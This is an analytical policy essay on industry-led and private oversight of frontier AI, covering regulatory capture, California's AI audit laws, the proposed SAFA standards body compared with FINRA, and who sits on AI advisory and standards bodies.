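Competition among overseers could help prevent capture, because an industry would have to win over many of them instead of one. A government could also close a captured overseer without leaving developers unsupervised, and honest overseers would have a reason to expose a lax competitor.

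A developer that can choose its overseer needs to find only one that will ignore a serious problem. Suppose each overseer independently has a 10% chance of being willing to do so. With a single agency, the developer has a 10% chance of getting away with it. With five overseers to choose from, the chance that at least one is willing is 41%. If officials assigned the overseers, the chance would fall back to 10%, and a bad overseer would affect only the developers assigned to it. So whether competition protects against capture depends more on who chooses the overseer than on how many there are. But under assignment, overseers would have less reason to invent cheaper and better methods, because these wouldn't bring them clients.

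Car inspections provide some evidence that customers reward leniency. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Unlike motorists, who gain nothing from a strict test, AI developers may want a certificate that customers and insurers believe. But losing one client would hurt an overseer with five possible clients far more than losing one motorist would hurt a testing station. There may also be few overseers to choose from. Fathom told California legislators in 2025 that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

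To counter leniency, Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge private regulators by results. That should work for bank fraud, which happens often enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose developers under a good overseer have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and developers under a bad one have a 2% chance. After ten years, the good overseer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the bad one has an 82% chance, so a clean record does little to distinguish them. A government would need some other test, such as giving overseers a model with a known flaw and seeing which of them find it.

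The government body that issues the licences could also be captured. Its job would be easier than a central regulator's because it would examine a few overseers instead of every model, but developers and overseers would have reasons to lobby it. Established overseers might ask for demanding licence conditions that keep out new competitors, as Stigler would have predicted.

### Paying regulators to be vigilant

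In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled how a government should reward private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whatever has worked well for others. In their model, AI companies choose whether to develop their systems safely, and regulators choose how much effort to put into detecting companies that don't.

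Bova and his colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail. Suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator $1 million and the bounty is $4 million. Companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave safely under them, so a thorough regulator catches nobody and loses $1 million. A lax regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and companies learn to cut corners.

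The researchers recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have detected. With the same invented figures, a thorough regulator now keeps $3 million. A lax one gets $4 million if nobody discovers its failure and nothing otherwise, so it can expect an average of $2 million if the government discovers half of such failures. Thorough inspection is more profitable as long as the government discovers more than a quarter of them.

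In the model, vigilant incentives could encourage regulators to invest in better ways of evaluating AI systems. But the researchers acknowledge that they don't model regulatory capture, which could change the result a great deal. If a company in the example gave a lax regulator another $2 million in fees, the government would have to discover more than three-quarters of the failures to make thoroughness more profitable. The scheme also assumes that the government can sometimes find what a private regulator missed, so the government needs its own expertise.

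### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that borrow from these proposals. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated overseers called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law.

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, resembled Ball's proposal but protected companies more. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification would have been a defence against claims for injury and property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have covered both the developer of a certified system and businesses that used it. The analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could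 not sue the company or the developer.

The same analysis raises the problem that overseers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's author agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence.

By July 2026 the bill was quite different. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a seven-member state commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones. The overseers would have checked whether systems met the advanced standards. Legislators dropped the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill.

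| | March 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates overseers | Attorney General | Business and Consumer Services Agency, on criteria from the commission | Government Operations Agency |
| Overseers' main task | Certify that developers take heightened care | Check systems against advanced standards | Assess the risks of AI systems |
| Effect of a favourable result in court | Defence against most injury and damage claims | Audit is relevant but not conclusive | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
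| Listed grounds for removal include serious harm by an approved system | Yes | No | No |

According to the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for overseers and procedures for suspending or removing them. The procedures must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an overseer's integrity, objectivity or competence.

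Nearly all of these concern an overseer's conduct, whereas Hadfield and Clark would judge it by its results. The agency might still treat an overseer that repeatedly missed dangerous flaws as incompetent, but the law doesn't require the agency to measure such failures.

An overseer may accept payment at market rates from a developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must also be free of the developer's control. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but it can still pay the full fee for a critical one and hire someone else the next year, so much of the pressure to be lenient remains. In an Indian experiment with pollution auditors, changing who chose and paid them made their reports more accurate.

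AB 1405 has more detailed rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, only state-registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. They can't audit their own work or a company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

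Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could discuss a job with the company days after giving it a favourable report. In 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, amendments to the bill were meant to "further restrict the revolving door", but on this point the enacted law is weaker than the earlier drafts.

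Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 also dropped Ball's main incentive, since a good audit no longer guarantees protection in court. This may have improved the bill. A court that must decide how much an audit counts can give more weight to a thorough one than to a superficial one, so a developer has some reason to choose a stricter overseer, to the extent that the court can tell the two apart.

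The public will learn little from the audits themselves. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Under SB 813, the overseers' annual reports to the state must cover their methods and changes in their governance and funding, but needn't include findings about any particular model.

### Who supported the laws and who objected

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements. Supporting a law that imposes no duty on developers commits a company to almost nothing. But OpenAI and Anthropic also backed an Illinois bill that makes annual audits compulsory, which is better evidence that they accept outside checks. Anthropic has proposed that developers be required to work with independent evaluators who can publish their disagreements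 with the company, and that governments explore licensing such evaluators.

Trade associations were more hostile. The Business Software Alliance objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face conflicting standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every field that uses AI.

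Critics outside the industry had different complaints. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so victims shouldn't lose their right to sue because a private body had set poor ones. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected to privatising government authority over such an important industry, and doubted that any American organisation, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the original requirements.

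The final law dropped the near-immunity that the consumer groups opposed and the commission that the Chamber opposed, and it gave Fathom a designation it can apply for. Peltzman's theory would predict a bargain like this among organised groups, though legislators could also have found the objections convincing.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. The laws require an outside auditor, but they let the company choose which one.

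In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would require the largest frontier developers to hire a federally licensed overseer twice a year. Overseers would see unredacted records, and their findings would go to a federal centre, which could refer cases to the Attorney General. The bill is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than California's laws are.

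On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), his order also raises the possibility of placing the new overseers inside frontier AI companies. Overseers based at a developer would see far more than those who visit for an audit, but they would also spend every day with the people they are meant to judge, and Kwak would expect them to adopt those people's views as a result.

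## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, read by each view

California's laws let a developer choose its overseer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to go further and found one. The views on whom oversight serves lead us to expect different things of such a body:

| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture | Public-interest account | Coordination account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Leading developers hold most of them, and smaller rivals have none | Developers hold most of them, or can block decisions | People independent of the developers have a majority | Every major developer has one |
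| Money | Fees and testing costs that small firms struggle to pay | Contributions that developers can withdraw | Taxes, or a levy that developers can't withhold | Contributions from all members, so that nobody rides free |
| Thresholds | Low enough to burden newcomers | High or vague enough to exempt a lot | Set by how dangerous a model is, whoever made it | Set to include everyone who could overtake a careful developer |
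| Sanctions | Strong, especially exclusion from the market | Weak or none | Strong enough to stop a release | Strong enough to make cheating unprofitable |

Industry funding alone does little to distinguish the four views, because it is compatible with all of them. Weak sanctions are better evidence, since only corrosive capture predicts them without further assumptions. They could also be consistent with coordination if developers gained little by departing from the shared rules.

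### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, was still running the company when he published his plan for the authority on 14 July 2026. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up managing Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair. He had worked on the plan for months. Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he decided to publish it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he called a "warning shot". Anthropic and OpenAI had also delayed releases under pressure from the Trump administration, and Hassabis thought that settling such matters case by case couldn't last.

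In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He didn't say how many seats either group would get, or whether the large developers would have any. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

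The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would voluntarily share it for review "up to 30 days before release". The tests would cover dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

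Two details matter for capture. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still comply. The body would also, at first, develop its tests in consultation with the developers it was testing. Hassabis saw the danger that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them. He wanted the body to learn to write tests that developers hadn't seen, but set no date for that. He also left open who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

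Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation of regulatory capture. Whether it does depends on how the thresholds change. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. If the thresholds stay fixed, open-weight models will cross them about four months after the leading models do and face the same tests. If the thresholds rise as fast as the best models improve, open-weight models may never cross them, but then an untested model could by May match one that was dangerous enough to test in January. Hassabis wanted regular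 updates "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which sounds more like rising thresholds.

Open-weight developers that did cross the thresholds would also have difficulty dealing with weaknesses found after release. Hassabis expected developers to work with the body on critical ones, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Hassabis had shown the plan to nearly every major AI company before he published it, and the response was warm. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at an AI safety non-profit, accepted a voluntary start on pragmatic grounds, but he wanted a precise roadmap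 to a mandatory system, and independent audits.

The other two chief executives had different first choices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared them that July. Amodei wanted the equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from the start. Altman wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a US-led forum of countries. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

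### The draft executive order

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation of companies with state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen a draft and were cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) says the order had reportedly stalled by 28 August.

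In May, Trump had cancelled the signing of a different order at the last minute. That order would have given the government itself up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites reports that technology companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14. Trump later signed a slimmer version.

The accounts of who stopped the August draft rest on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump of their concerns about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. Stan instead relays that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, because the president's advisers were already divided. If the first account is right, Musk helped stop a plan much like the one he had praised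 in July. He and Meta had denied swaying Trump over the May order.

### What the three companies plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from The Information's anonymous sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. On 24 September, its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named SAFA, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

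Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary for Chinese readers, gives more of the detail. The White House had reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. SAFA would then have four tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
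- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The last task would give SAFA great influence over private oversight. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government licenses the overseers. Under SAFA, a body that the developers founded would decide who was qualified to audit them. A strict auditor could then lose its certificate, which would be much worse than losing one client.

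The companies haven't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. CAISI already does some testing, but members of the working group reportedly doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The companies also haven't decided who could join SAFA or exactly which models would count as frontier models. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models count, and the working group did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry still feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards.

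The people reportedly considered for chief executive, chair and other senior posts include:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump;
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden;
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state;
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

The group considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, for scientific adviser, along with Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies are already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar. Li cautions that they had not formally approached some of the people on the list, and that some might no longer be under consideration. The list suggests that the founders wanted people both parties would respect, but it doesn't show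 whether those people could overrule a founder. Christiano's board seat would also give him ties to one of the companies under review.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched. In July, Hassabis hoped for a working body "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed American brokers to regulate themselves through an association supervised by the SEC. Brokers didn't have to join, but members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

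The Securities Exchange Act entitles member firms to fair representation in the choice of directors, and requires some directors to represent investors and the companies that issue securities. FINRA's rules go further by requiring public governors to outnumber industry governors, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under FINRA's by-laws, member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. Nguyen and her colleagues warn that a public majority may still drift from the public interest, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest.

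Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. A firm's fees depend largely on its revenue, its number of registered staff and its trading, so large firms pay the most. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend or bar a broker, and expel a member, which generally ends a firm's business with the public. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, its largest penalty at the time.

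FINRA must file new rules with the SEC, and most need SEC approval after a public comment period. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, review its penalties, remove its officers for serious failures, and revoke its registration.

Critics still think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thought some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. For example, a firm that saved $4 million a year by neglecting compliance and paid a $5 million fine every three years would come out $7 million ahead over each three-year period. SLCG, a consultancy, examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled none, while SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has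 some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

Kahn also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of individual investors, and that whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

The whistleblowers' complaint is only an accusation, but it would matter a great deal for AI if true. A self-regulator can look busy by punishing many small offenders while doing little about the most powerful firms it oversees. SAFA would oversee only a few developers, nearly all of them powerful.

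### What SAFA loses without a government above it

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
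| Money | Member fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, once tests are compulsory | Not announced |

Compulsory membership is the most important feature of FINRA that SAFA would lack. If holding back a model for two months at SAFA's request would cost a member $600 million in sales, and leaving SAFA would cost it $200 million in lost trust, the member would leave. A broker that leaves FINRA loses nearly all of its American customers, so FINRA can impose penalties that a voluntary body couldn't.

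Nobody outside the industry would approve SAFA's rules. A weak FINRA rule has to get through public comment and SEC review, which at least forces FINRA to defend it. A developer that thought SAFA had treated it unfairly could not appeal to the SEC, as a broker can. This could matter most to small companies, which are most likely to suspect that their competitors wrote the rules against them. SEC supervision also protects much of FINRA's work from antitrust suits, a protection the developers lack.

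A purely private body would also have more trouble protecting secrets. Nguyen and her colleagues note that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hassabis's version would have worked with federal agencies and the national laboratories on such tests. SAFA could still ask these agencies and laboratories for help, but they wouldn't have to give it.

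Nguyen and her colleagues would divide the work between separate institutions. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Developers would have to promise both several years of funding and access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Unlike a change to the board, this arrangement would protect the standards even if every board member sympathised with the companies, but it depends on someone outside the industry being willing to pay.

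### Gadinis's case for leaving the White House out

A government supervisor protects the public only if the government wants to protect it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks an American AI agency would fail for this reason (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so an AI regulator would work for a president who could fire its head at will. If he is right, the SEC, which supervises FINRA, also answers to the White House, so even an exact copy of FINRA would have a less independent supervisor than FINRA used to have.

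Gadinis thinks AI companies already have much of what a regulator would ask for, such as published safety frameworks, internal review committees and some outside testing, but lack a written standard and auditors to check that each company has followed it. He takes his model from accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has had a veto over who joins the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

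This is a better design for SAFA than anything the companies have announced, because it separates those who pay from those who decide. But the history supports the people who want a government involved. The club reformed because the SEC withheld something the club wanted. Someone would have to put similar pressure on SAFA, and if the White House won't, foreign regulators, insurers and large customers are the most likely to do it. The reform came 28 years after the club began, and AI developers expect dangerous models much sooner than that.

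Formal independence did not shield the accounting board from political pressure. In October 2008, with banks failing, European governments pressed the board to relax its rules on how banks value their assets, and it did so within days, without its usual consultation. Still, a president who can fire a regulator can get what he wants faster than a government that has to pressure a private board, and no single government can appoint that board. Gadinis's argument therefore works better against a new federal agency than against all government involvement.

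### The plan against the predictions

Corrosive capture best explains what the plan leaves out. SAFA has no announced sanctions and no supervisor, and one of its tasks is to interpret promises that the companies wrote themselves. According to Li's summary, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by creating a new organisation. The problem for this view is that the three companies asked for federal oversight first. They might have done so for show if they had known that the White House would refuse, but in July Hassabis said that what he was hearing from the administration was "very positive" and that he expected results within months. On 30 November, Amodei went further and suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*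 (2026).

The best evidence of corrosive capture here concerns Meta and Nvidia. If the unnamed sources are right, the heads of the two companies used their access to the president to stop a regulator, although other companies had asked for oversight. Both had commercial reasons. Meta would have faced tests and perhaps delays, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down. The two men also argued in public that AI needs no new rules of this kind, and they may believe it.

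People who suspect that large firms are using oversight to keep competitors out can point to the power to define a frontier model and certify auditors. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the developers' safety views were "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked "huge moats" while cheaper open-weight models were catching up. Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. That suspicion fits the request for federal rules, which would have bound rivals too. It fits SAFA less well, since a voluntary body can't keep anyone out of the market and the reported plan initially leaves out the developers it would supposedly hurt. Meta, the most prominent opponent, could easily afford the tests.

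A believer in this view would reply that the barrier comes later, when a legislature takes the standards that companies wrote while membership was voluntary and makes them compulsory because no others exist. Hassabis openly planned to go from voluntary to compulsory tests, though he presented this as a safeguard. We could tell whether it is a barrier or a safeguard by seeing whether start-ups and open-source developers get a vote before the standards become law.

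The public-interest account explains SAFA's planned tasks. Incident reports and outside tests would give the public some of the information it lacks, and several of the listed candidates have no obvious reason to favour the developers. But the account also predicts independent control and the power to stop a release, and the companies have announced neither. Nguyen and her colleagues add that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Supporters of this view would probably say that companies are building SAFA because the state hasn't acted, which the order of events supports but which doesn't make SAFA any more public.

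The order of events also fits the coordination account. Developers who want their rivals to be careful would prefer a law that binds everyone, but would settle for an agreement among willing developers if they couldn't get that law. This explains, without assuming the developers are selfless, why three competitors with different first choices ended up planning one body, and why that body is weaker than Amodei's or Hassabis's first choice.

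The coordination account can't easily explain how such a body would hold together. It would have no known penalty for a member that cheated, and no power over Meta, which rejects industry-wide coordination. Developers outside the body could keep advancing while its members paused. If Mozilla's estimate is about right, the three companies could pause together for only about four months before the best open-weight models caught up. That would be long enough to repair a faulty safeguard, but far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

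## Who sits on the bodies, staffs them and is heard by them

SAFA's founders have not announced its board, so the number of seats developers will hold is not yet known. Counts exist for several other bodies, but people disagree about what an industry seat means. It may bring in expertise, since a developer's staff know things about its models that outsiders don't. It may also give the company influence over rules it will later have to obey. On the coordination account, the seat is also a commitment, because an executive who has agreed to a rule in front of her competitors will find it awkward to break. One seat can have all three effects. FINRA tries to get the expertise while limiting the influence by having more public governors than industry ones.

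### A board of chief executives

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. Thirteen ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The other nine included civil rights leaders, researchers, a governor, a mayor and Arati Prabhakar, whom SAFA's founders have reportedly considered for a senior post.

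Industry held 13 of the board's 22 seats, but those thirteen members included the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which buy AI systems and could suffer if those systems fail. Only five came from companies that build frontier models, counting Amazon's cloud business. The secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, had deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat. The board was therefore a poor place for developers to make commitments to each other, since one of their main rivals was missing.

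In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that recommended responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. In January 2025 the Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. This ended the board after about nine months, even though thirteen chief executives had seats on it.

### The committee that writes Europe's standards

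Little-known committees can matter more than better-known ones. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and technical standards supply the detail. If a company follows the official standards, authorities presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Whoever writes the standards therefore has a large say in what compliance means. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes them under two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which run it together.

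Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that these standards bodies are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Of the 143 JTC 21 members the campaign group identified, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

The group asked the European Commission (2025) whether it had official figures and how it prevented capture by a few large companies. The Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the committee's discussions so that the standards would stay in line with the Act.

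Counting consultants with company staff makes the industry's share look larger, though some consultants may work mainly for public clients. National standards bodies, not the 79 individually, vote on the final text, and the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. But the voters usually start from a draft that somebody else wrote, and a company that can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years has many chances to shape that draft. A charity with one part-time expert might have the same number of seats but far less influence.

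The committee's minutes would help show who proposed what, but they aren't public. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It also complained that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish information about JTC 21's members and the interests they represent. The Ombudsman decided the complaint deserved an answer and opened an inquiry, but this doesn't mean the complaint was right.

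### Access to the drafting of the EU code

The EU is relying on a code of practice for general-purpose models until standards are ready. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 people commented on drafts and attended meetings. Model providers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs, but most other participants were not.

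Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes this as an example of large technology companies weakening the rules on advanced AI. A count of participants would not show the difference in access. If 20 of the 1,000 had come from model providers, they would have made up only 2% of the participants, but they would have had meetings with the drafters that the other 980 did not.

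The drafters have a decent reason to hold such meetings. If they want to require a particular safety test, they need to know whether the developers, who would have to carry it out, can do so. But a developer that says a test is impractical may mean that it is expensive, and people outside the meeting can't challenge the claim. Publishing what the companies told the chairs would have kept most of the benefit and let independent researchers reply.

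The workshops did not commit the companies to the finished code, either. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the most elaborate appointment procedure of any body discussed here. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The secretary-general, António Guterres, then proposed 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two members share a nationality. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

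Members of the UN's independent panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, but some have employers with a stake in the subject. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works at a Microsoft laboratory. A rule against employees of AI companies would have excluded both. It would also have deprived the panel of people who know how large companies do AI research, and two members can't outvote the other 38.

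*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, by Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026), raises concerns about what the panel has not made public. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not say how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether the support was in money or in kind. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. The UN requires members to disclose any conflicts, but readers of the panel's report can't check what they disclosed. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

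Outside donors were probably hard to avoid, because the General Assembly had told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources while the UN was running out of money. When a journalist asked how he would manage this, he said he was sure there would be many possibilities of finding funds.

The Umeå researchers worry about governments as much as companies. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI panel's reports would face anything similar. The UN says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which eases the concern about UN officials but leaves some doubt about member states, because the panel was created before its basic rules were settled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*,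 governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution. At the IPCC, an assembly of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

The researchers also criticize the panel's use of evidence. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. An industry can influence a body this way without having a seat on it. The researchers noticed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, and they say that the missing information is not evidence of capture. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating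 the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea.

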